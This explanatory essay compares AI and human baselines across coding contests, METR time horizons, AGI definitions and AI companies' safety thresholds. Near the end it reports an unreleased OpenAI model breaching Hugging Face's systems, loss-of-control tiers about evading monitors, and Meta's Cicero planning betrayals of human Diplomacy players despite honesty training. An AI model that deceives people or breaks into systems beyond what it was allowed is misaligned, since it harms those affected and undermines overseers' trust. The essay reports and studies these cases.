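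The system had no internet access, but its software let it use extra computing power during the contest. Each wrong submission added five minutes to a penalty that only breaks ties, so the system's repeated failures on the hardest problems did not lower its ranking.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, reported that its agent had already won an open AtCoder heuristic contest, finishing ahead of 804 human participants in a four-hour event. In May 2025, an agent of the same name had placed 21st in a contest with 1,000 people, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. First place among 804 people in an open contest is not necessarily more impressive than first among a dozen finalists, because the open contest includes many weaker entrants, while finalists have often won such contests.

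The human lead at the olympiad also ended in 2026. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report that Nvidia's system scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best student. They ran it during the contest, before the problems were public, under the same time limits, submission limits and internet ban as the students. The run was unofficial, and olympiad staff did not supervise it.

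Nvidia's system worked on each problem in five rounds. In each of the first four, it wrote 200 programs, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used the partial scores to guide the next round. In the last round it wrote 1,000. In total, it wrote up to 1,800 programs for the 50 submissions it could make on a problem, and it used as many as 760 of Nvidia's processors. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the resources in this comparison were not equal.

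In five runs after the contest, a more general version of the system averaged 521.7 points, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. At least one run would have finished just below the best student, so the system was usually, but not always, good enough for first place.

### Whether an equal rating means equal skill

A contest rating combines performance on many kinds of problem into one number. LiveCodeBench Pro, a 2025 benchmark, tested whether a model and a person with similar ratings have similar abilities. Zheng and colleagues collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the olympiads and similar contests as soon as they were released. Olympiad medalists labeled each problem by the knowledge and type of thinking it required.

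The best model then, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, had a rating of 2116. It solved 83% of easy problems, 53% of medium ones and none of the hard ones, which have difficulty ratings above 3000. The researchers concluded that models were far below human grandmasters, which was correct in 2025. But the zero doesn't show that the model differed from people with the same rating. Codeforces defines a problem's difficulty as the rating at which a contestant has a 50% chance of solving it, so the Elo formula gives a person rated 2116 this chance on a problem rated 3000:

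1 / (1 + 10^((3000 − 2116)/400)) = 0.6%

A typical human at that level would also be likely to solve none.

The ratings by topic are better evidence of a difference. The model o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level on combinatorics, dynamic programming and segment trees (a data structure), but its rating fell to around 1500 on interactive problems. People's ratings varied less between topics. The models did best where they could apply a known technique or reason step by step, and worst where a short solution depended on noticing something new.

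The medalists also compared 125 failed submissions from o3-mini, an earlier model, with 125 from humans of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in algorithm logic than the humans and 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. It also failed the examples given in the problem statements 45 more times. Part of that last difference arose because people could run their programs before submitting them and o3-mini could not. The difference in algorithm errors is harder to explain by the inability to run programs.

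Tools and repeated attempts also affect the rating. OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and the ability to run code. Zheng and colleagues tested o4-mini-high without either and reported 2116. The different conditions account for at least part of the 603-point gap. By the Elo formula, a person rated 2719 would finish ahead of one rated 2116 about 97% of the time.

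Newer models have much higher ratings. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* page, which collects published results, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887. That rating would give it about a one-in-three chance of solving a problem rated 3000. The 2026 AtCoder final was a harder test of the weakness that the medalists had found. Dębiak said its algorithm problems required a lot of thought but relatively little code, and OpenAI's system solved all of them.

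Some current models still perform unevenly, however. In the single-attempt olympiad test, GPT-5.5 scored 28.6 points above the average contestant on one problem, but less than half the gold medalists' average on two others. The average contestant's score barely changed between problems. A rating based mostly on problems that suit a model could therefore overstate how well it would do in the next contest.

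Contest organizers may be making such problems less common. Over successive contests, the rating of o4-mini-high fell from above 2300 to around 1900. Zheng and colleagues suggest that organizers began choosing problems that were hard for AI, to discourage contestants from cheating with it. If cheating is common, some of the human results on Codeforces come partly from AI, as with the crowd workers who used language models. Supervised, in-person finals are less exposed to cheating.

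### Contest entrants and working programmers

None of these pools is a sample of professional programmers. Li and colleagues call contest entrants a self-selected subset of programmers, and finalists are selected from that subset. Most professionals have never trained for a contest, so an AI at the 50th percentile of olympiad students would probably beat far more than half of them on olympiad problems.

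A programming contest rank is much weaker evidence of ability in a software job than of ability in contests. Contest problems come with a full description, automatic grading and a deadline a few hours away, while work on real software also depends on existing code and unclear requirements. The top student at an olympiad may never have worked on a program that other people had to maintain.

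## Timing AI against hired programmers and researchers

Ordinary software work has no rankings like those contests produce. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, therefore hires people, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt programming and research tasks. It measures each task's difficulty by how long they take. It reports an AI's result as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the AI completes in 50% of attempts.

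The two hours in a two-hour time horizon are how long the task takes a person, though many readers think they are how long an AI can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They used 170 tasks, from picking the shell script out of four file names (about three seconds) to speeding up a program that tests financial trades (about eight hours). The calculation has five steps:

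1. METR recruits baseliners with relevant skills and gives them the tasks.
2. It times the attempts that succeed and averages them to get a length for each task.
3. It runs each AI about eight times on every task and records how often it succeeds.
4. It fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

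chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length, h is the AI's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance is 50%. For an AI with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1, it is 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. The Elo formula has the same shape, with a second player in place of the task.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. In a note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β). In the original study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. At that ratio, OpenAI's o3, with a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, would have had an 80% horizon of roughly 18 to 28 minutes.

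A model can consistently succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Whose times count

Kwa and colleagues describe the baseliners as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They were much more skilled than a sample of the public would be, but METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster.

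Slower people make the AI look better on this measure. If the hired people need four hours for a task instead of two, and the AI still succeeds half the time, the AI gets credit for a four-hour task. Several choices about which times to count therefore change the measured time horizon even though the AI's results stay the same.

METR estimates how long a task takes people using only their successful attempts. Baseliners succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) on the longer tasks, compared with 236 of 249 (95%) on the tasks that take seconds. Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in two hours, another finishes in four, and the third gives up after eight. METR would take the geometric mean of the first two times, √(2 × 4), or about 2.8 hours. Counting the third attempt as an eight-hour success would raise the mean to 4 hours, which would still be too low because that person had not finished.

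METR left out failed attempts because baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. That justifies leaving out some of them, but a person who ran out of ideas after eight hours shows that the task can take longer than eight hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises AI time horizons by 28% to 47%.

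The choice of average matters somewhat less. An ordinary mean gives more weight to slow attempts than a geometric mean does, so it would be 3 hours instead of 2.8 in the example and would raise the average times across METR's data by about 25%.

METR also asked baseliners to finish as quickly as possible and paid bonuses for speed. A bonus makes people hurry, which shortens the recorded times and lowers the AI's horizon. It may also lead some people to abandon a slow attempt or submit careless work. Those attempts count as failures and drop out of the average, which lowers it further.

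The longer tasks averaged only about three or four successful attempts each, and for 21 tasks the researchers had no human times and estimated the length themselves. Random errors in these figures partly cancel out. If one person's time typically differs from the average by a factor of 2.3, the geometric mean of four people's times typically differs by √2.3, or about 1.5, and errors on different tasks cancel further. A pool of people who are consistently too slow or too fast is a bigger problem, because adding more tasks doesn't correct it. ErnestScribbler calculated that a consistent error as large as the spread between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

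The doubling time, which measures how quickly horizons grow, was much more stable, moving by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the growth rate would be wrong too. Counting only successful attempts could have a similar effect even if METR assigned tasks at random, since the people who finish the hardest tasks are probably the best ones.

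### Contractors and the people who maintain the code

A programmer's speed depends on familiarity with the code as well as skill. Someone who has worked on a piece of software for a year knows where things are, while a contractor first has to find them. METR compared contractors with the people who maintain its code on five issues from that code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix them.

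Dividing a time horizon by these factors gives a rough idea of what it would be in maintainers' hours.

| Contractor time | Maintainer time at a factor of 5 | Maintainer time at a factor of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 10 hours | 2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 27 hours | 5.4 hours | 1.5 hours |

An AI that can do "ten-hour tasks" might therefore save an experienced employee between half an hour and two hours. Kwa and colleagues' results on METR's issues support this reading, since AI agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict but about as well as the contractors' times would. METR now advises thinking of its two-hour tasks as ones a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours.

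The factor can also be expressed as months of AI progress. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The delay before an AI reaches a given horizon in maintainers' hours instead of contractors' hours is

delay = doubling time × log₂(factor)

The faster AI improves, the less the choice of baseliners changes the date at which it passes a given mark. A factor of 5 is 2.3 doublings, or about 8 months, and a factor of 18 is 4.2 doublings, or about 15 months. At the original study's doubling time of roughly seven months, the same factors would have meant 16 and 29 months.

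Dividing every horizon by a constant factor, such as five, moves the whole line on the chart down but doesn't change the doubling time. The doubling time does change if the factor depends on the length of the task. For example, if maintainer time rises with contractor time to the power of 0.8, familiarity saves proportionally more time on long tasks, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 3.6 / 0.8, or 4.5 months.

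Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from issues in public software projects. Its task lengths are estimates of how long an engineer would need after a few hours of getting to know the code. METR's contractors took longer than those estimates, especially on the easiest tasks. AI time horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The larger underestimates on the easiest tasks probably explain part of that difference.

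The range of 5 to 18 comes from only five issues at one organization and the few people who worked on them, so it does not describe programmers in general. The gap might be smaller for well-documented software and larger for an old system that only two people understand. The test is good evidence that familiarity can matter a great deal, but the conversions in the table are only illustrations.

### METR's results in November 2026

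By 2026, METR's original tasks were too easy for the best models. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and even much lower estimates were highly uncertain. For example, it had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes.

Changing the tasks also changed the estimates for the same models. When METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, according to METR's announcement. The doubling time for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

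The November update added harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. That is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This is a little slower than the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, but comparing two models tested on different tasks is only a rough check.

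The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization tasks, but they did worse on some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two examples. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its employees considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found, however, that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

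The new baselining method uses both timed attempts and estimates of difficulty. The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original collection. Timing people on such tasks is expensive because a single attempt at a 27-hour task takes more than three working days and may fail.

Suitable baseliners are also becoming harder to find. The essay *cyborg evals* argues that engineers used to working with AI are now slower without it than engineers were before language models existed. In its invented example, a task that took eight hours in 2024 takes 20 hours today. If METR timed its old tasks before this change and its new ones afterwards, the new tasks would appear 2.5 times longer than they should, equal to almost five months of AI progress at the current rate. The essay also cites a METR survey in which 30% to 50% of developers said they had held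 back some tasks from a study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The developers who remain willing may not be typical.

Letting baseliners use AI would avoid that problem, but the result would measure people and AI together, as in the recent matches between Metaculus's Pros and bots.

### Critics who think the figure is too high

Most objections to METR's figures concern its tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic grading. Real work often has neither. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. But models improved at a similar rate on both halves, so this objection applies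 more to the level of the time horizons than to their growth.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's figures with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on September 1, Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend.

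Naam extrapolated the longer figures in this comparison from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks; METR did not measure them. Part of the gap may also come from whose time was measured. If the companies measured their tasks in the time of employees who know the code, adjusting by METR's factor of 5 to 18 could shrink the 33-fold gap to about 2- to 7-fold. Messier work or stricter judgments of success could explain the rest. Even so, Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of an AI company employee's work.

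A separate problem is that the 80% horizon is ambiguous. According to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an 80% success rate can mean that an AI succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, or that it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length. Suppose an AI solves half of all one-hour tasks 99% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. Someone choosing tasks at random should expect a success rate of about 70%. But on the scale that METR's curve uses, a task midway in difficulty between the two kinds would have a success rate of 89%.

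The essay argues that METR's figures are close to the first meaning but about ten times too long for the second. METR fits one curve to all the tasks without estimating each task's difficulty separately, so the curve should already reflect some of this variation. The two meanings agree at 50%, so the 50% horizon is safer to quote.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether human time measures difficulty evenly. Using results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks, Fithian estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. An AI's time horizon could grow faster between 2 and 30 minutes without its ability improving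 any faster.

### Critics who think the figure is too low

METR requires an AI to succeed half the time at every task length, but human baseliners succeed less often as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing the AI's success rate with theirs instead. Suppose baseliners complete 40% of the eight-hour tasks they attempt and an AI completes 45%. METR's method would give the AI a horizon of less than eight hours, even though it did better than the baseliners.

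The essay estimated that, by this standard, AI would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR gives less weight to the human success rates because the people hired to provide the baselines had weak incentives to complete long tasks. Someone who can earn money by starting another task may sensibly give up, while an employee would have to continue. The essay describes the human data as imperfect but still a better reference than a fixed 50% success rate.

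METR's November results agree with this forecast for coding and optimization, where models now usually match or beat the people tested, but do not extend it to designing evaluations. The two methods also suit different decisions. An employer choosing between a contractor and an AI would want to know which succeeds more often, while someone who needs the work to succeed would care about the AI's success rate even if people do no better.

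The critics on both sides mostly disagree about how long the horizons are, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. They disagree less about whether AI is improving quickly on well-specified software tasks. The choice of baseliners therefore affects claims about the trend much less than it affects forecasts that depend on an AI reaching a particular horizon by a particular date.

### RE-Bench and the effect of the time limit

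An earlier METR study, *RE-Bench* by Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024), found that whether people or AI scored higher could depend on how long they had. The benchmark contains seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research, such as making a piece of code run faster. The study collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts and scored them on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 1 is a strong reference solution. About 82% of the attempts scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat the reference.

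| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI scored 4 times as high as the human experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best AI |

These models are from 2024, so the results are out of date. They still show why a claim that an AI "outperforms experts" at research should include the time limit. The AIs could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as people, but people made better use of extra hours.

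The 32-hour human result is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, and no one worked for the full 32 hours. The AI result is also the best of many short attempts, so neither result shows what a typical expert or a single AI run would achieve.

METR recruited its experts from several sources, including its staff's professional contacts, applicants for its research jobs and graduate students. The "human experts" therefore included both people already known for this kind of work and people still training for it. A different mix could have changed the average score and the time at which people overtook the AI.

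The time-horizon study later reused the RE-Bench tasks and gave each a fixed length of eight hours. It counted an AI as successful if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's method to a different benchmark, notes that RE-Bench participants could use language models. That help probably raised the score an AI had to reach and so lowered the AI's time horizon, though it could not shorten the tasks' fixed length.

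### An employee standard and a contractor standard

Epoch AI tested models on its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026. Its staff graded the work of six recent models by hand against the quality they would expect from an Epoch employee, and no model met that standard on any task. When the standard was a contractor's work instead, two Claude models passed on one task, the analysis of a data center.

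Employees know what their organization has published, what its readers need and which findings matter. Contractors usually lack that background, as METR's test on its own code showed, so employers accept less from them.

GPT-6.2 Astra's grades averaged 65% of the employee standard and Claude Fable 5.2's averaged 82%, although the two models score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble recognizing the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an AI that reviews its own work could miss the faults that Epoch's staff noticed.

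Epoch's employees know what good work looks like in their organization, but the standard they expect is not a measured human baseline, and their own first drafts might sometimes fall short of it. Having several employees do the same tasks and grading their work blind would show how often people meet the standard. The result is good evidence that these models could not yet replace Epoch's staff on the tasks it chose, but weaker evidence about employees elsewhere, because the tasks came from a single research group.

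### An audit of 115 human baselines

METR and Epoch give much more detail about whom they compared AI with than many studies do. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 studies that compared AI models with people, and concluded that the methods were often neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of "superhuman" performance.

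Studies often used small samples of whoever was easy to reach, without defining the population those people were supposed to represent or calculating how many they needed. Many also reported a human average without a margin of error, or left out details such as the participants' instructions and pay.

Wei and colleagues turned their recommendations into a checklist for human baselines, from design to publication. They recommend that researchers define the human population of interest, explain how they recruited from it and justify the sample size. They also recommend giving people and AI the same test items and comparable instructions, and reporting any differences in time, tools or training. The checklist also covers checks on the quality of people's work, statistical tests of the difference between people and AI, and the release of data that others can reanalyze.

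METR's original study would do well on several items in this checklist. It describes its baseliners' professions and experience, and METR has published data that critics have used to recalculate its results. It would do less well on sample size, because a typical longer task had only three or four successful attempts. Whether contractors or maintainers are the right comparison depends on what someone wants to know about the AI, so the checklist can't settle that question. But researchers who followed it would have to name the group they chose, and readers need that information to relate "ten hours" to their own work.

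## How human-level claims enter risk estimates, company rules and law

People who define levels of AI, or write company safety rules and laws, also choose comparison groups, but they usually describe them less fully than Wei and colleagues' checklist would require. Some name a group that nobody has tested, and others set a threshold without requiring anything to happen when an AI reaches it. Readers need to know which people a document refers to, whether anyone has measured an AI against them, and what must happen if the AI reaches the threshold.

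### Three definitions of general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do most of the mental work people can do. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), all at Google DeepMind, objected that such descriptions don't specify which tasks or which people, and proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI".

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
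| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

A skilled adult is anyone who has the relevant skill, so the comparison group for English writing includes only people who are literate and fluent in English. The comparison group changes from unskilled people to skilled adults between the scale's two lowest levels, Emerging and Competent. An AI that outperforms every unskilled person at a task may still be only Emerging, because Competent requires it to match the median skilled adult. A general system qualifies for a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks.

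Morris and colleagues did not always keep to this pool. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. That compares the system with the public, most of whom can't draw well, rather than with people who have the skill. They called their ratings approximate, and they did not propose a benchmark or set the share of tasks that an AI must pass.

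A newer Google DeepMind proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), uses a broader comparison group. It would give AI systems and a large sample of people the same tasks, instructions and tools, then report what share of the sample each AI outperforms on each of ten abilities, from perception to social cognition. The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues wanted to cover the full range of human ability but also test knowledge that people normally gain through schooling. Their example profiles are invented, so no real AI has a rating yet.

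*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". It divides intelligence into ten components worth 10% each and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Each score is the share of the listed abilities that a model has, so GPT-5's score does not mean that it outperformed 57% of adults.

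### One system under all three definitions

Suppose an AI writes short programs better than everyone who can't program and better than 30% of those who can. If 10% of a broad sample can program, the AI outperforms

90% + (30% × 10%) = 93%

of the sample. It would be at the 93rd percentile for this task in Burnell and colleagues' framework. On the Levels of AGI scale it would be at the 30th percentile of skilled adults and would miss the Competent level. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues the task wouldn't count at all, because they left out specialized job skills.

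The three definitions also treat a single serious weakness differently. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories, and a later system could do the same while earning full marks on everything else.

| | Levels of AGI | Burnell and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities combine | Most tasks must reach the level | Each of ten abilities gets its own percentile | Ten scores add up |
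| Rating of the imagined system | Competent AGI or higher, if it matches skilled adults on most tasks | Probably below the median on memory or learning, a "significant" weakness | 90%, short of AGI |

Even "well-educated" could mean having finished high school or having a degree. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) reproduces US Census figures in which about 91% of adults aged 25 and over had finished high school and 37% had at least a bachelor's degree. An AI that outscored 40% of the degree holders and 70% of the other high-school finishers would be at the 40th percentile among degree holders and about the 58th among everyone who had finished high school.

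People already disagree in this way about real models. The website Keep the Future Human lists OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as examples of weak AGI, which performs tasks at an average human level. Hendrycks and colleagues rate GPT-5, a later model, as little more than halfway to AGI.

None of the three definitions requires a developer to do anything, but Morris and colleagues connect their levels to risks to help policymakers plan. They expect job displacement at the Expert level, and they expect the most extreme dangers, such as an AI deceiving its operators to pursue a mistaken goal, mainly at the two levels above it. At lower levels, they expect harm to come more from how people use AI. They also rate autonomy separately, because a very capable system that acts only when asked poses different risks from one that acts on its own.

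### Why rules on misuse name novices

Company safety rules attach consequences to their thresholds, and the right comparison group depends on the harm the company wants to prevent. For misuse, it needs to know how many more people could do damage with the AI's help than without it:

added successful attacks = number of people trying × (chance of success with AI − chance without it)

Suppose 1,000 novices each have a 0.1% chance of a successful attack alone and a 2.1% chance with an AI. The AI adds 20 successful attacks. If it also raises the chance for 20 experts from 30% to 50%, that adds only four more. An AI could help the novices this much while knowing less than any of the experts, so a contest between the AI and experts would not measure this risk. A better test would randomly assign novices to work with or without the AI and compare how far they got.

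A company can hand research over to an AI only if the AI does the researchers' work well enough, and outperforming beginners is very weak evidence of that. Experts are also the relevant users when the danger is a weapon that nobody can build yet, because a novice may not be able to use advanced help.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains both kinds of comparison. It has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three categories.

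| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors, who can then create known threats | The model enables "an expert" to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack, without human help |
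| AI self-improvement | Its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | The model is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", so even the novice group excludes most of the public. A model that reaches High in the biological category needs safeguards against misuse before release, as well as stronger security. A model that reaches High in the self-improvement category needs only the stronger security. If a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

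### Frozen baselines in safety rules

OpenAI's High thresholds for biology and self-improvement use baselines from fixed years. For biology, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For self-improvement, it compares its researchers with their own performance in 2024.

Fixing the date makes sense because if OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, every step could look small even as the total danger grew. For example, if each of six releases raised a novice's chance of success by half a percentage point, the total increase would be three points.

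The drawback is that the earlier conditions are hard to recreate. People in a control group today would have to work without tools they use every day, so the measured benefit of AI would include the drop in their performance from losing those tools. METR's baselines have the same problem.

The phrase "mid-career research engineer" is also less precise than it looks, because OpenAI requires the model only to have the impact such an engineer would have as an assistant, not to match the engineer task by task. A model with poor judgment could meet that bar by running experiments very quickly. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework gives no details of the capability tests, so an outsider can't tell how OpenAI would measure the impact.

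### Entry-level researchers and whole teams

Other companies have chosen different grades of researcher. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised, set one threshold at fully automating the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". For weapons, the policy referred to people with a basic technical background, much like OpenAI's novice. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework set a threshold at fully automating the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

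An AI might not reach these bars in order of the researchers' seniority. To automate a whole entry-level job, it would have to do even the hardest and least defined parts, which an assistant can leave to someone else. A model could therefore have the impact of a mid-career assistant before it could replace a beginner. "Any team" is probably the hardest of the three bars, because it includes the company's best team.

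All three groups are also inside the company that wrote the rule. A "researcher at Anthropic" has passed a selective hiring process, so an entry-level employee there may be stronger than an experienced researcher elsewhere. As with METR's contractors and maintainers, the same job title can refer to people who work at very different speeds.

### The Critical rating that needed no human baseline

In August 2026, OpenAI applied a Critical threshold to a model called Astra, in the one category where neither threshold names a human group. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the model met it. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at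 this level.

OpenAI had already acted on the possibility. On August 18, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and was keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold. Many research tasks related to Astra or cybersecurity were also on hold until security was tightened. A different unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but OpenAI said its new measures were not simply a reaction to that breach.

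This threshold depends on what an AI can do to real, well-protected systems. Testers can check whether a newly found flaw works without knowing how many security specialists could have found it. A human comparison would help estimate how much attackers gain, since a flaw that thousands of people could find adds less danger than one that only the AI can find. But OpenAI did not need that comparison to decide that Astra required stronger safeguards.

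According to Axios, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The framework's references to novices and mid-career engineers may therefore change.

### "Expert-level" in California and Europe

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk to include a model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. "Expert-level" describes the quality of the help, so the person who receives it could be a novice.

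The law requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It doesn't define "expert-level" or prescribe a test for it, so in practice the companies decide how to measure expertise. A model that gives expert-level help does not automatically become illegal.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to the California law and is also the company's public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) published it on May 28 and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The middle of the new document's three weapons tiers refers to the same novice as the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's example of the help in this tier is information similar to what a person would get by talking directly with subject experts. The tier therefore refers to two groups,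 with novices as the users and experts as the standard of help.

The governance framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold, starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet both use the same wording for help to novices. Help too weak to make an attack on a city likely could still make a smaller attack likely, so what counts as "meaningful" help should probably depend on the size of the harm.

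For Europe, OpenAI describes the risk as lowering "the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or increasing the harm they can do. This also implies a comparison with people who currently fail, but it does not specify a profession or percentile. The description fits misuse well and lets the developer choose the test subjects.

OpenAI comes closest to an ordinary human-level claim in its tiers for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. A model in the lowest tier lacks abilities approaching those of expert humans. A model in the middle tier has an impact "broadly equivalent to an expert human executing complex, sustained tasks". A model in the highest tier is superior to "the most expert humans" on most complex projects.

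Each tier also includes a level of deception, which makes some systems hard to place. A model that could manage long projects as well as an expert but could not hide its actions from monitors would meet half of the middle tier's description. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those related to self-improvement, and does not specify which experts' work would serve as the baseline.

Persuasion has no comparable scale. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of that framework, and the governance document describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory. A finding that AI persuades people better than debate champions therefore triggers no fixed response under either document. OpenAI argues that monitoring how people use a released model is better suited to stopping influence campaigns than testing the model before release. That is reasonable for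 organized campaigns, which leave traces across many accounts, but monitoring can begin only after release.

### Cicero as evidence of deception

Researchers also use results against human players as evidence for broader arguments about risk. In *AI Deception*, a 2024 survey of AI systems misleading people, Park, Goldstein and colleagues used Meta's Diplomacy-playing system, Cicero, as a leading example. Meta said it had trained Cicero to be largely honest and helpful to the people it spoke with, but Park and colleagues examined its conversations and found planned betrayals. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move against England, then promised England its protection.

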